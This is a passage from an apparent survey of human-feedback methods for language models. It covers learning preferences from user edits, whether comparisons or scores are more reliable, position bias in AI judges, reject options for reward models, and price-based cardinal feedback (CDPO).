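An edit also contains clues about what the user will want next time. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that records these clues as text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. After a substantial edit, a language model describes the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, informal". CIPHER stores the description with a numerical representation of the request. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past requests, merges their descriptions into one and adds it to the prompt. The user can read and correct the description.

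If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it used for that draft. A model asked to explain such a small edit would infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft had already satisfied them.

Across 200 requests from a simulated user, CIPHER cut total editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The matching step was essential because the user's preferences depended on the type of document. On summaries, methods that kept one description for all documents needed more editing than a method that learned nothing. On both tasks, a system that knew the true preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER.

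Gao and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Seven evaluators, by majority vote, preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best alternative in 11 of 15 comparisons. Three other people edited summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the system that was given the preferences.

Misra and colleagues took their two tasks from this work but trained the model's parameters instead. Liang and colleagues tested a harder form of inference on code, where a model sees a suggestion and the developer's first edit and has to predict the final version. On 15 purpose-written problems, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. In most of their errors, frontier models undid the developer's edit and restored the original suggestion. Fine-tuning small models on real edits made them less likely to change lines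 they should have left alone, but the best of them scored only 0.53. They improved least on changes to what the code does, which made up 56% of the edits in the data.

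## Whether judges compare more reliably than they score

The usual argument for collecting judgments of quality as comparisons depends on three premises: judges compare more reliably than they score, comparisons retain the information needed for training, and reward models trained on comparisons lead to better outputs. Even if the first is true, a reward model could learn more from rough scores than from consistent comparisons that contain less information. Reliability is the easiest premise to test, because researchers can ask people to judge the same items in both formats and count how often the judges contradict the facts, each other or themselves.

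### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose the shop has two supervisors, one of whom scores every reply a point higher than the other. The strict one would give reply A a 3 and reply B a 2, and the generous one would give them a 4 and a 3. If both supervisors score both replies, they agree that A is better. But if the shop saves money by collecting one score per reply, the strict supervisor may score A while the generous one scores B. Both replies then get a 3, and the scores no longer show that A is better. A comparison avoids this because the same supervisor sees both replies, and either supervisor would choose A.

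We can split the score that rater $j$ gives to reply $i$ into the reply's quality $q_i$, the rater's generosity $b_j$ and a random error $e_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The difference between one rater's scores for A and B is then

$$s_{Aj} - s_{Bj} = q_A - q_B + e_{Aj} - e_{Bj}$$

A rater's generosity doesn't affect a comparison because it raises both scores equally, and the same goes for anything else that does so, such as a good mood. It also doesn't matter whether the rater uses the whole scale or only 2 to 4, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order.

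The shop can remove generosity from scores too, by standardising them, which means subtracting each supervisor's average and dividing by the spread of her scores. This requires a fair number of scores from each supervisor, and it misleads if one of them handles the harder customers, because her low average then reflects the drafts she saw rather than her strictness. Neither method removes a supervisor's taste for a certain kind of reply, such as a courteous one.

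Comparing two replies doesn't cancel the random errors a supervisor makes in judging each one. If she compared them by scoring each in her head and choosing the higher, her comparisons would be exactly as reliable as the order of her scores before rounding. So when the same person sees both replies, comparing can be more reliable than scoring only if the scale forces her to round, or if seeing the replies side by side changes how she judges them.

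### Seven tasks asked both ways

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to answer with numbers or to choose the larger of two quantities. In one task, some workers estimated the distance between two cities, while others said which of two pairs of cities was further apart.

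To measure errors the same way in both versions, the team turned the numbers into orderings by comparing each person's answers from one question to the next. A tie counted as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, have no correct answers, so their error rate is the rate at which people disagreed with each other.

| Task | Wrong when compared | Wrong when scored | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
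|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

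Comparing was more reliable than scoring every time. This can't be because some raters score more generously than others, since each ordering came from one person's own scores and any offset cancelled out. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring each item and then subtracting. For example, someone who has no idea how many kilometres separate two cities can still have a good sense of which of two pairs of cities is further apart. Rounding and ties probably explain some of the remaining difference.

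Converting scores to orderings is slightly unfair to scoring, since it discards the size of each difference. The times also favor comparing less than they seem to, because the comparing version presented the questions in pairs and so probably required about half as many answers. If so, a single comparison took longer than a single score for the taglines, the circles and the search results.

Judging taglines is the task most like judging a chatbot's replies, and it has the smallest gap, at two percentage points. The gap for distances is much larger, but that task uses a physical unit that people can't estimate. "Quality" has no such unit, so we shouldn't expect comparison to have as large an advantage when people judge text.

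### Noise matters more than format

A comparison gives only one of two answers, whereas a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, so it might seem that scores must win once there are enough of them. The theorem in the same paper shows otherwise. Suppose raters spread $n$ judgments evenly over $d$ items. If each score is the item's true quality plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best method of estimating the qualities has an average squared error per item of

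$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

With 10 items, 100 scores and a noise of 1 point, this is 0.1, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.3 points. For comparisons that follow Thurstone's model with noise $\sigma_o$, the corresponding error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1/4 that gets smaller as the gaps in quality grow relative to the noise. All these expressions contain $d/n$, so doubling the number of judgments halves the squared error for scores and, within the bounds, does the same for comparisons. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the same result for a wider family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. The choice between the formats therefore turns on how noisy each judgment is, whatever the number of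 items or judgments.

Comparisons can perform as well as scores because, when two items are nearly equal, a small change in the gap between them strongly affects what share of people prefer one. Under Thurstone's model, comparing two such items gives about 64% as much information about the gap as a numerical estimate of it with the same noise. If the gap is twice the noise, that falls to 13%, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. This loss of information is why $\kappa$ appears in the bounds.

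The theorem doesn't show how much less noisy the shop's comparisons need to be than its scores, because even when $\kappa$ is at its largest, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem also doesn't account for how generous each supervisor is. It treats the noise in every score as independent, but a strict supervisor is strict every time, so asking her for more scores won't average out her strictness.

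The 2014 paper advises measuring the noise in both comparisons and scores on a few items with known answers. That works for distances, but there is no known answer to which of two good replies is better, so the usual substitute is to measure how well raters agree.

### Translations, where scores held their own

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured agreement between raters on 800 machine translations of German talks into English. Sixteen students scored the translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw them as 400 pairs and chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters also agreed with themselves. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected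 by chance.

| | Scores | Standardised scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed about equally in both formats. Standardising the scores made agreement slightly higher for scores than for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement from standardising suggests that the students used the scale differently from one another. Comparing may have made each person more consistent, but with so few raters the difference between 0.40 and 0.51 could easily be chance. The alphas also aren't perfectly comparable, because the one for scores counts a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

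The students found comparing only slightly easier than scoring, rating it 5.7 on average against 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those who scored had trouble weighing different types of error. Pairs that were similar or similarly bad gave trouble to those who compared, even though the team had picked pairs that were far apart on an automatic measure.

Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that the common belief that comparisons are easier had "turned out to be false" for translation, citing agreement of 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures come from the same data after the original team had dropped the least consistent raters, which left 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 comparers. When the team instead dropped the most disputed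 translations, agreement was higher for comparisons (0.35) than for scores (0.32). The full data support only the weaker claim that neither format was clearly more reliable.

The 2018 study also trained one reward model on standardised scores and another on comparisons. The score-trained model's rankings of new translations correlated better with their closeness to a human translation (0.22, compared with 0.13 for the comparison-trained model). Using the score-trained model as the reward for training the translation system raised the system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while using the comparison-trained model raised it to 27.8.

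The team also ran the experiment with simulated judgments, computed by a formula from the human translations, and the gap was just as large, at 0.26 against 0.13. A formula gives the same result every time, so the advantage must come mostly from what scores contain or how the models learn from them, rather than from scores being more reliable. It is therefore evidence about the other two premises.

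### Paintings judged both ways by the same experts

One group of students scored the translations and another compared them, so differences between the groups could have hidden a real effect of format. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* by having the same people do both. They recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories of 50 paintings, to judge brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, choosing a winner or a tie on each criterion.

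The team turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. $W$ averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion.

Part of this gap arises because each expert compared each painting about 24 times but scored it only once, so errors had more chance to average out in the comparisons. A fairer test uses the same 612 pairs and infers a winner or a tie from each expert's two scores. Agreement was still higher for comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, another measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing and 29% when scoring.

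Some experts scored much more generously than others, but that can't explain this result either, because ranking the paintings by a single expert's scores removes the difference. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though each had studied reference paintings for every level and could look at them again while scoring. Rounding is a better explanation. Scoring fifty paintings on five levels produces many ties, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of cases, which made it hard to tell paintings apart by their scores. It may also have helped that the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them.

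For the specialists, the advantage of comparing was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, the vaguest criteria, but for the workers in the seven tasks it was smallest for the taglines. This is possibly because the specialists share a tradition and mostly disagree about how to turn their judgments into scores, whereas members of the public have different tastes in advertising and so still disagree when they compare.

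Comparing also took the experts much longer, about 108 hours in total versus about 7 for scoring. Two experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 when they compared and 0.62 when they scored. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard formula for the reliability of averages, the average of nine scoring experts would then be roughly as reliable as the average of five comparing experts. The nine would need about 4 hours in total and the five about 36. This somewhat overstates the time comparing requires, because a simulation with a language model's judgments suggested that far fewer pairs would have given almost the same ranking. Someone who can find only five experts may also have to use comparisons to reach that reliability.

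### How the scores fixed the scale

No expert compared a landscape with a portrait, so the comparisons couldn't place the three categories on one scale or show how good the best landscape was. Zhao and colleagues used scores to do both.

For each category and criterion, they chose up to two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, taking those on which the experts' scores differed least. These paintings served as anchors. The team then processed the comparisons with Elo, the rating system used in chess, which raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after each game. After every pass through the data, they pulled each anchor's rating $q$ part of the way back towards the target $\bar{q}$ for its level:

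$$q \leftarrow q + 0.15\,(\bar{q} - q)$$

An anchor that had drifted 100 points above its target therefore moved back by 15. Finally, a logistic curve converted all the ratings to the 1-to-5 scale:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

The team chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors from all the categories together.

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two methods put the paintings in almost the same order with or without anchors, with correlations above 0.99. But their final scores differed by an average of 0.28 points without anchors and 0.16 with them. The comparisons determined the order, and the anchors mainly affected where the paintings fell on the scale.

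Two methods that share their anchors can agree even if the anchors are wrong. No expert served on two panels, so the common scale also depends on a 4 from the landscape specialists meaning the same as a 4 from the portrait specialists.

### The same judge on another day

Experts with clear criteria are fairly consistent over a short period. When Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs in each expert's comparisons, the experts repeated their first answer between 78% and 93% of the time.

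Ordinary users choosing between chatbot replies are less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

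Each person judged answers to her own questions, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes. This is the kind of fluctuation Thurstone described, and it was larger where the preference was weaker, as his model predicts. Some of the changes may have been from a preference to "about the same", so 32% is an upper limit on outright reversals. With 75 pairs, the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points either way.

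The retest included no scores, so it can't show that scores would have been less stable. But *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) found that when workers rated the same summary again a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 on average. It also found that different workers were more likely to agree on a summary's rank than on its rating.

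People can also be consistent within each format and still contradict themselves between formats. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same replies, and the two conflicted for about 60% of pairs. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats gave opposite winners for 14% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

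| | Tie when compared | Same winner in both | Opposite winners | Winner only when compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13% | – | – | 28% |
| Scores differ | 18% | 27% | 14% | – |

When the annotators' scores and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues say the same annotators gave both, though one example in the original study mentions separate "annotators responsible for rankings". That doubt doesn't apply to the study's AI judge, GPT-3.5, which gave both kinds of judgment. Its scores and comparisons produced opposite winners for 9% of all pairs, or 38% of the pairs where both produced a winner.

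The two formats conflicted more often when the replies were close in quality, where random error has the most effect. But Bansal and colleagues also found signs that people weigh qualities differently in each format. In one case, annotators who compared two replies liked one for being dense and found the other dull, while annotators who scored the replies marked the first one down for being dense. If the formats measure slightly different things, the one with more consistent answers isn't necessarily the better measure of what the shop wants.

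### AI judges and the order of the replies

Language models now make many of these judgments, and they have a weakness that a rater's generosity doesn't resemble. They often favour whichever reply appears in a certain position. A bonus for the first position doesn't cancel within a comparison, because only one of the replies gets it. If the bonus is $b$, the chance of choosing A under the Bradley-Terry model is

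$$\sigma(r_A - r_B + b) \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad \sigma(r_A - r_B - b) \text{ when A comes second}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and the bonus for coming first is 2, the judge picks A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. Asking in both orders solves the problem in principle, because the average of the two log-odds, 3 and −1, is the true gap of 1. But it doubles the number of judgments, and if the bonus is very large, the judge almost always picks the same position, so its answers contain almost no information about quality.

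Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first, and 57% after they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. They then showed each pair in both orders and made the judge choose a winner. The judge picked the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

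The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. When the article came after them, it favoured the second position by 3.6 to 1. This may help explain why studies disagree about individual models. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that GPT-4o-mini prefers the first answer, but in Zarei and colleagues' tests it leaned towards the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) also finds a preference for the second answer in GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger one in Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

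Contradictions fell by 44% to 65% when the judge was allowed to answer "equal" and assessed the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Some of that drop occurs because the study counts answering "equal" in both orders as consistent. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no contradictions, even though it never identified a better summary.

### Whether AI judges should score instead

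Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that question. The order of the answers varied between repeats, which may have caused some of these reversals. The same judges also scored each answer separately, and their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10.

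Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice makes weak differences look decisive. But the answers averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so close to the top of the scale that the scores may have hidden some real differences. He also deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and judges would probably be steadier on a more typical mix.

AI judges tend to give most answers one of a few scores, so ties are frequent. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes this problem and cites research on marking essays in which AI comparisons agreed with human marks much better than simple AI scores did.

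There is a cheap way to recover finer scores. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so developers can take the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \cdot P(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives one text a 60% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 6, 30% of a 5 and 10% of a 4. The most likely score is 6 for both texts, but the weighted averages are 6.5 and 5.5.

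Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested this on three collections of political texts. They worked out a reference ranking from human comparisons and checked how well AI judgments reproduced it. Comparisons beat the judges' plain scores, but weighted scores matched or beat comparisons. These are the rank correlations for Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model they tested, with five worked examples in the prompt:

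| Texts and what the judge assessed | Comparisons in both orders | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers: fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Campaign advertisements: negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Speeches in Congress: grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The reference came from comparisons, so if it favoured either format, it should have favoured comparisons. This supports the idea that rounding causes much of the disadvantage of scores. A person who gives a 6 can't easily report how close she was to a 7, but a model's probabilities contain that information.

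The method has limits. Llama 3.3 70B put so much of its probability on one score that weighting barely changed the result, and companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the probabilities. Licht and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning before answering can concentrate the probability on a single number, which is a problem because many judges now reason first. Negativity is also a narrower property than the overall quality of a reply.

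Scoring also has order effects, because the prompt has to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measures them by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. The choice of scale could matter too, but *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely treated it as an experimental variable.

### Which question suits which task

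Comparisons have the clearest advantage when people can perceive a difference but have no intuition for the unit of measurement. A supervisor may be very bad at estimating how many minutes a complaint will take to resolve but good at judging which of two will take longer. Comparisons also suit a small set of important items, such as the shop's ten standard templates, especially if trained judges share the same criteria. A five-point scale would hide most of the differences between ten good templates, and 45 comparisons would cover every pair.

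Scores make more sense for thousands of everyday drafts. Each supervisor would score enough of them for the shop to standardise her scores, and the time saved could be used to get a second opinion. If two drafts contain different errors of similar importance, as many of the translations did, comparing them is hard and scoring may be no worse. If supervisors want different things from a reply, they will disagree in either format.

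For AI judges, probability-weighted scores are a good default when the probabilities are available and spread over several numbers. Otherwise, comparisons are probably better, provided the judge sees each pair in both orders and can declare a tie.

Ordinary raters plausibly compare texts more reliably than they score them, but the evidence suggests that the advantage is modest and that scoring is sometimes just as reliable. The shop could test this on its own replies by having both supervisors score and compare the same 50 pairs, in random order, and do so again a week later. It would then turn the scores into orderings, count how often each supervisor contradicted herself and her colleague, and divide by the hours spent. The painting experts did better with comparisons on every measure of agreement, but comparing took them 15 times as long.

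## What comparisons leave out

Even if comparisons are slightly more reliable than scores, they may be worse training data because they contain too little information. If the shop knows only that reply A is better than reply B, it can't tell whether A is good enough to send, or how much it would lose by sending B instead.

### When both drafts are bad

A pairwise comparison records which draft is better, but not how good either one is. Suppose a customer asks whether she can wash the electrical base of her kettle. One draft tells her to rinse it and let it dry, and the other tells her to rinse it and switch it on straight away. Both are dangerous, but the supervisor prefers the first. Another customer asks how to descale a kettle, and the policy writes two excellent drafts, one slightly clearer than the other. The shop logs one win for each question. Adding a constant to every reward for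 one prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss, so a reward model can fit both judgments perfectly while giving the preferred dangerous draft a reward of 5 and the preferred descaling draft a reward of 1.

A real reward model would probably do better than this, because it learns from many prompts that safe and correct replies tend to win. But no particular score shows that a reply is fit to send. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises developers not to treat the raw score as an absolute measure of value, but to test the model on new comparisons and look at its effect on the policy.

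The shop runs into this problem whenever it has to judge a single draft. If it automatically sends every draft with a reward above 2, that cut-off may be too strict for one question and too lax for another. If it fine-tunes the policy on the winners of comparisons, the training texts will include dangerous drafts that won only because the other draft was more dangerous. And when no draft is acceptable, the policy should pass the question to a colleague, but supervisors who only compare attempted answers never judge that option.

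### Letting supervisors reject every draft

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrow a solution from economists' models of consumer choice, in which a shopper can always buy nothing. They let labellers reject all the replies. The reward of rejecting, $C(x)$, represents the labeller's standard for prompt $x$. Subtracting it from the reward of each reply gives a new reward $R$, on which rejection scores zero. The chance that the labeller chooses reply $i$ is then

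$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 is $e^0$, the term for rejection. If two drafts have rewards of 1 and −0.5, the supervisor picks the first 63% of the time and the second 14% of the time, and rejects both 23% of the time. Adding 2 to both rewards leaves the odds between the drafts unchanged, but the chance of rejection falls to 4%. The data can therefore determine the constant.

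A positive reward means that a labeller asked to accept or reject the reply on its own would accept it more often than not. The shop may want a higher bar for safety questions, such as a reward of 3, which corresponds to acceptance 95% of the time. The standard also varies with the prompt, because people demand more of a factual answer than of a poem, so replies to two different prompts can have equal rewards without being equally good.

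Some developers already let people reject both replies but don't train on those answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected over 40,000 comparisons from people who could answer "Neither response is valid". Nvidia removed every sample that received even one such answer. That makes sense for learning which reply is better, since a preference between two unacceptable replies means little. But it also removes the evidence about how good a reply must be to be acceptable.

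Removing only some of the rejections is also risky. Suppose supervisors accept a certain kind of draft 20% of the time, and the shop discards nine out of ten rejections to balance its data. The odds of acceptance in the data rise from 1:4 to 10:4, so the model learns to predict that supervisors will accept these drafts 71% of the time. The predictor trained mostly on its mistakes had the same distortion. Rho and Lee advise leaving the proportions alone and treating frequent rejections as a sign that the policy needs work.

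### Why the best of many drafts can still be unacceptable

Developers often have a policy write many replies and send the one with the highest reward. This usually improves quality, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system sends the top-scoring draft only if it scores above zero. Every draft for a hard question is unacceptable, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above zero. With one draft, the system sends a bad reply 5% of the time. With 32 drafts, it sends one 81% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

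Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that completed movie reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the labellers, and a completion counted as acceptable if it was more positive than negative. On 1,000 new prompts, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable completions when the policy wrote one per prompt. When the reward model picked the best of 32 completions per prompt, average sentiment improved, but the number of unacceptable completions it approved rose to 210.

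Their remedy is to raise the bar as the number of drafts grows. If $F(r)$ is the share of replies to hard prompts with rewards up to $r$, the bar $\tau_N$ for $N$ drafts satisfies

$$[F(\tau_N)]^N = F(0)$$

The chance that the best of $N$ such replies passes then equals the chance that a single one scores above zero. In the example above, a draft would have to be in the top 0.16% of drafts for hard questions. The policy generated up to two batches of 16 completions and stopped early if one passed. This reduced wrongly approved completions from 210 to 63, and average sentiment fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

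Every method in this experiment used a reward model trained with the option to reject, so the improvement came from the higher bar. The experiment doesn't show how an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have done. The test was also favourable, because the simulated labellers chose exactly as the formula assumes and sentiment has an obvious midpoint.

Another approach is to include a refusal among the replies. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions that come with retrieved documents. If the documents contain the answer, an attempted answer beats an abstention. If they don't, the abstention wins, and the method discards pairs of attempted answers as ties. For the shop, "I'll pass this to a colleague" could serve the same purpose. When supervisors compare it with the other drafts, its reward becomes the minimum that a draft for that question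 has to exceed.

### Two shops that agree on every pair

Knowing that a reply is acceptable doesn't show how much an improvement is worth. If a supervisor prefers one draft because it corrects a typo and another because it corrects the dose of a drug, the two preferences look the same in the data. Whitfill and Slocum prove that not knowing how much each improvement is worth can make it impossible to choose the right model.

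Suppose two shops must each choose between the same two models. The models give identical replies except to one question about returns, where model 1 is better, and one about deliveries, where model 2 is better. The shops agree on both comparisons, but one loses more money from poor replies about returns and the other from poor replies about deliveries.

| | Value of model 1's advantage on returns | Value of model 2's advantage on deliveries | Better model |
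|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $10 | $1 | Model 1 |
| Second shop | $1 | $10 | Model 2 |

If the shops compare replies to each question, they produce the same data. Any procedure that uses only these data must choose the same model for both shops, so it chooses the wrong one for at least one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the shops would agree on those too. This is why, according to the theorem, no procedure based only on such comparisons can select the preferred model for every set of preferences and every set of available models.

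This result is about the worst case. If one available model is better on every prompt, the shop doesn't need to know how much each prompt matters. But training usually involves compromises, because one set of parameters has to serve every prompt and the policy has to stay close to its starting point. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during DPO, the average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

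Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training needs cardinal feedback, but their proof depends just as much on which things people compare. The shops would give different answers if asked, "Would you rather have the better reply about returns or the better reply about deliveries?" Enough such choices between two options could reveal how much each improvement matters, without anyone giving a number. Ordinary preference data lack this information because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt.

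The same problem arises when people disagree about one prompt. Suppose two customers would each gain $1 from reply A, and a third would gain $10 from reply B. A wins two votes to one, but B creates more value in total. If the third customer gained only $1, the votes would be the same, but A would create more value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that populations with very different strengths of preference can produce identical comparisons.

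### What win rates measure

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference in reward from how often one reply wins. But a high win rate means that people can easily tell which reply is better, and the difference may still be trivial. Almost everyone prefers a reply without an obvious typo, just as almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to obviously dangerous advice. If the win rates are equal, the model assigns both improvements the same difference in reward.

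Comparisons can reverse the importance of two errors. Suppose 99% of supervisors prefer a reply without a typo, but only 60% prefer one with the right dose, because few of them know what the right dose is. The estimated reward gap is 4.6 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose, so training treats fixing the typo as more than ten times as valuable. Repeating the comparisons would make these estimates more precise without changing what they measure.

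Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model also fits their data badly, because the prices their labellers gave are more tightly clustered than a logistic curve predicts. This is weak evidence, because the logistic curve describes how judgments of a single pair vary, while the prices come from thousands of different pairs, whose true gaps could have almost any distribution.

### Putting a price on the difference

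To measure strength directly, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 price judgments from five labellers, a mix of students and freelancers. In some versions, labellers stated each improvement's value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a price.

The values that labellers assign often make sense. For a question about common data structures, one reply was a proper answer and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeller valued that difference at 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", both replies were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the labeller valued that difference at 0.13. DPO would give the two comparisons equal weight, counting each as one win.

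The reward model learns from a price $w$ by minimising

$$L = (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2$$

If the two replies start with equal rewards, a price of $10 pushes each reward with a strength of 20, and a price of 10 cents with a strength of 0.2. The ordinary pairwise loss would push with a strength of 0.5 for both. The push stops when the gap between the rewards reaches the price, $w$, and reverses if the gap exceeds it. Whitfill and Slocum also apply this price-based loss directly to the policy, as DPO does, and call the method cardinal DPO (CDPO).

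If a model's value is the sum of the values of its replies, then accurate prices for every pair of replies to every prompt would provably always identify the preferred model. This result is a reassuring check on the method, but no developer could collect all those prices.

### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment tested the theorem's central claim on a small scale. Labellers compared and priced replies to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only in their replies to those prompts. CDPO favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

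The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, which implies 12 ties, where the labeller liked both models equally and either choice counted as right. Without the ties, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that people's prices are consistent with their overall choices, though labellers may have remembered their prices when they chose. The team also tried several designs and expanded one that gave promising results, which may exaggerate CDPO's advantage.

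The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO was trained on the exact difference between two rewards, while DPO was trained only on its sign. CDPO's policy achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO's did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that prices would be worth collecting even if they cost ten times as much as comparisons. But the simulated prices contained no errors, so the experiment didn't test how well CDPO works with the noise in human prices.

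The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human prices.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
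| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as its designers intended. But on the unweighted measure, both methods were only slightly better than chance. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO favoured the preferred reply 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 the figure was 34% for both. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO won more than 1.5 times as many contests as DPO, but both models lost almost all of them. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment. It suggests that prices can shift a policy's priorities, but it doesn't establish how much better the policy becomes.

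### How far to trust the prices

Whitfill and Slocum collected hypothetical prices, and they cite research in which such prices were broadly similar to real payments. But two more recent studies of AI text, which also used hypothetical payments, had conflicting results.

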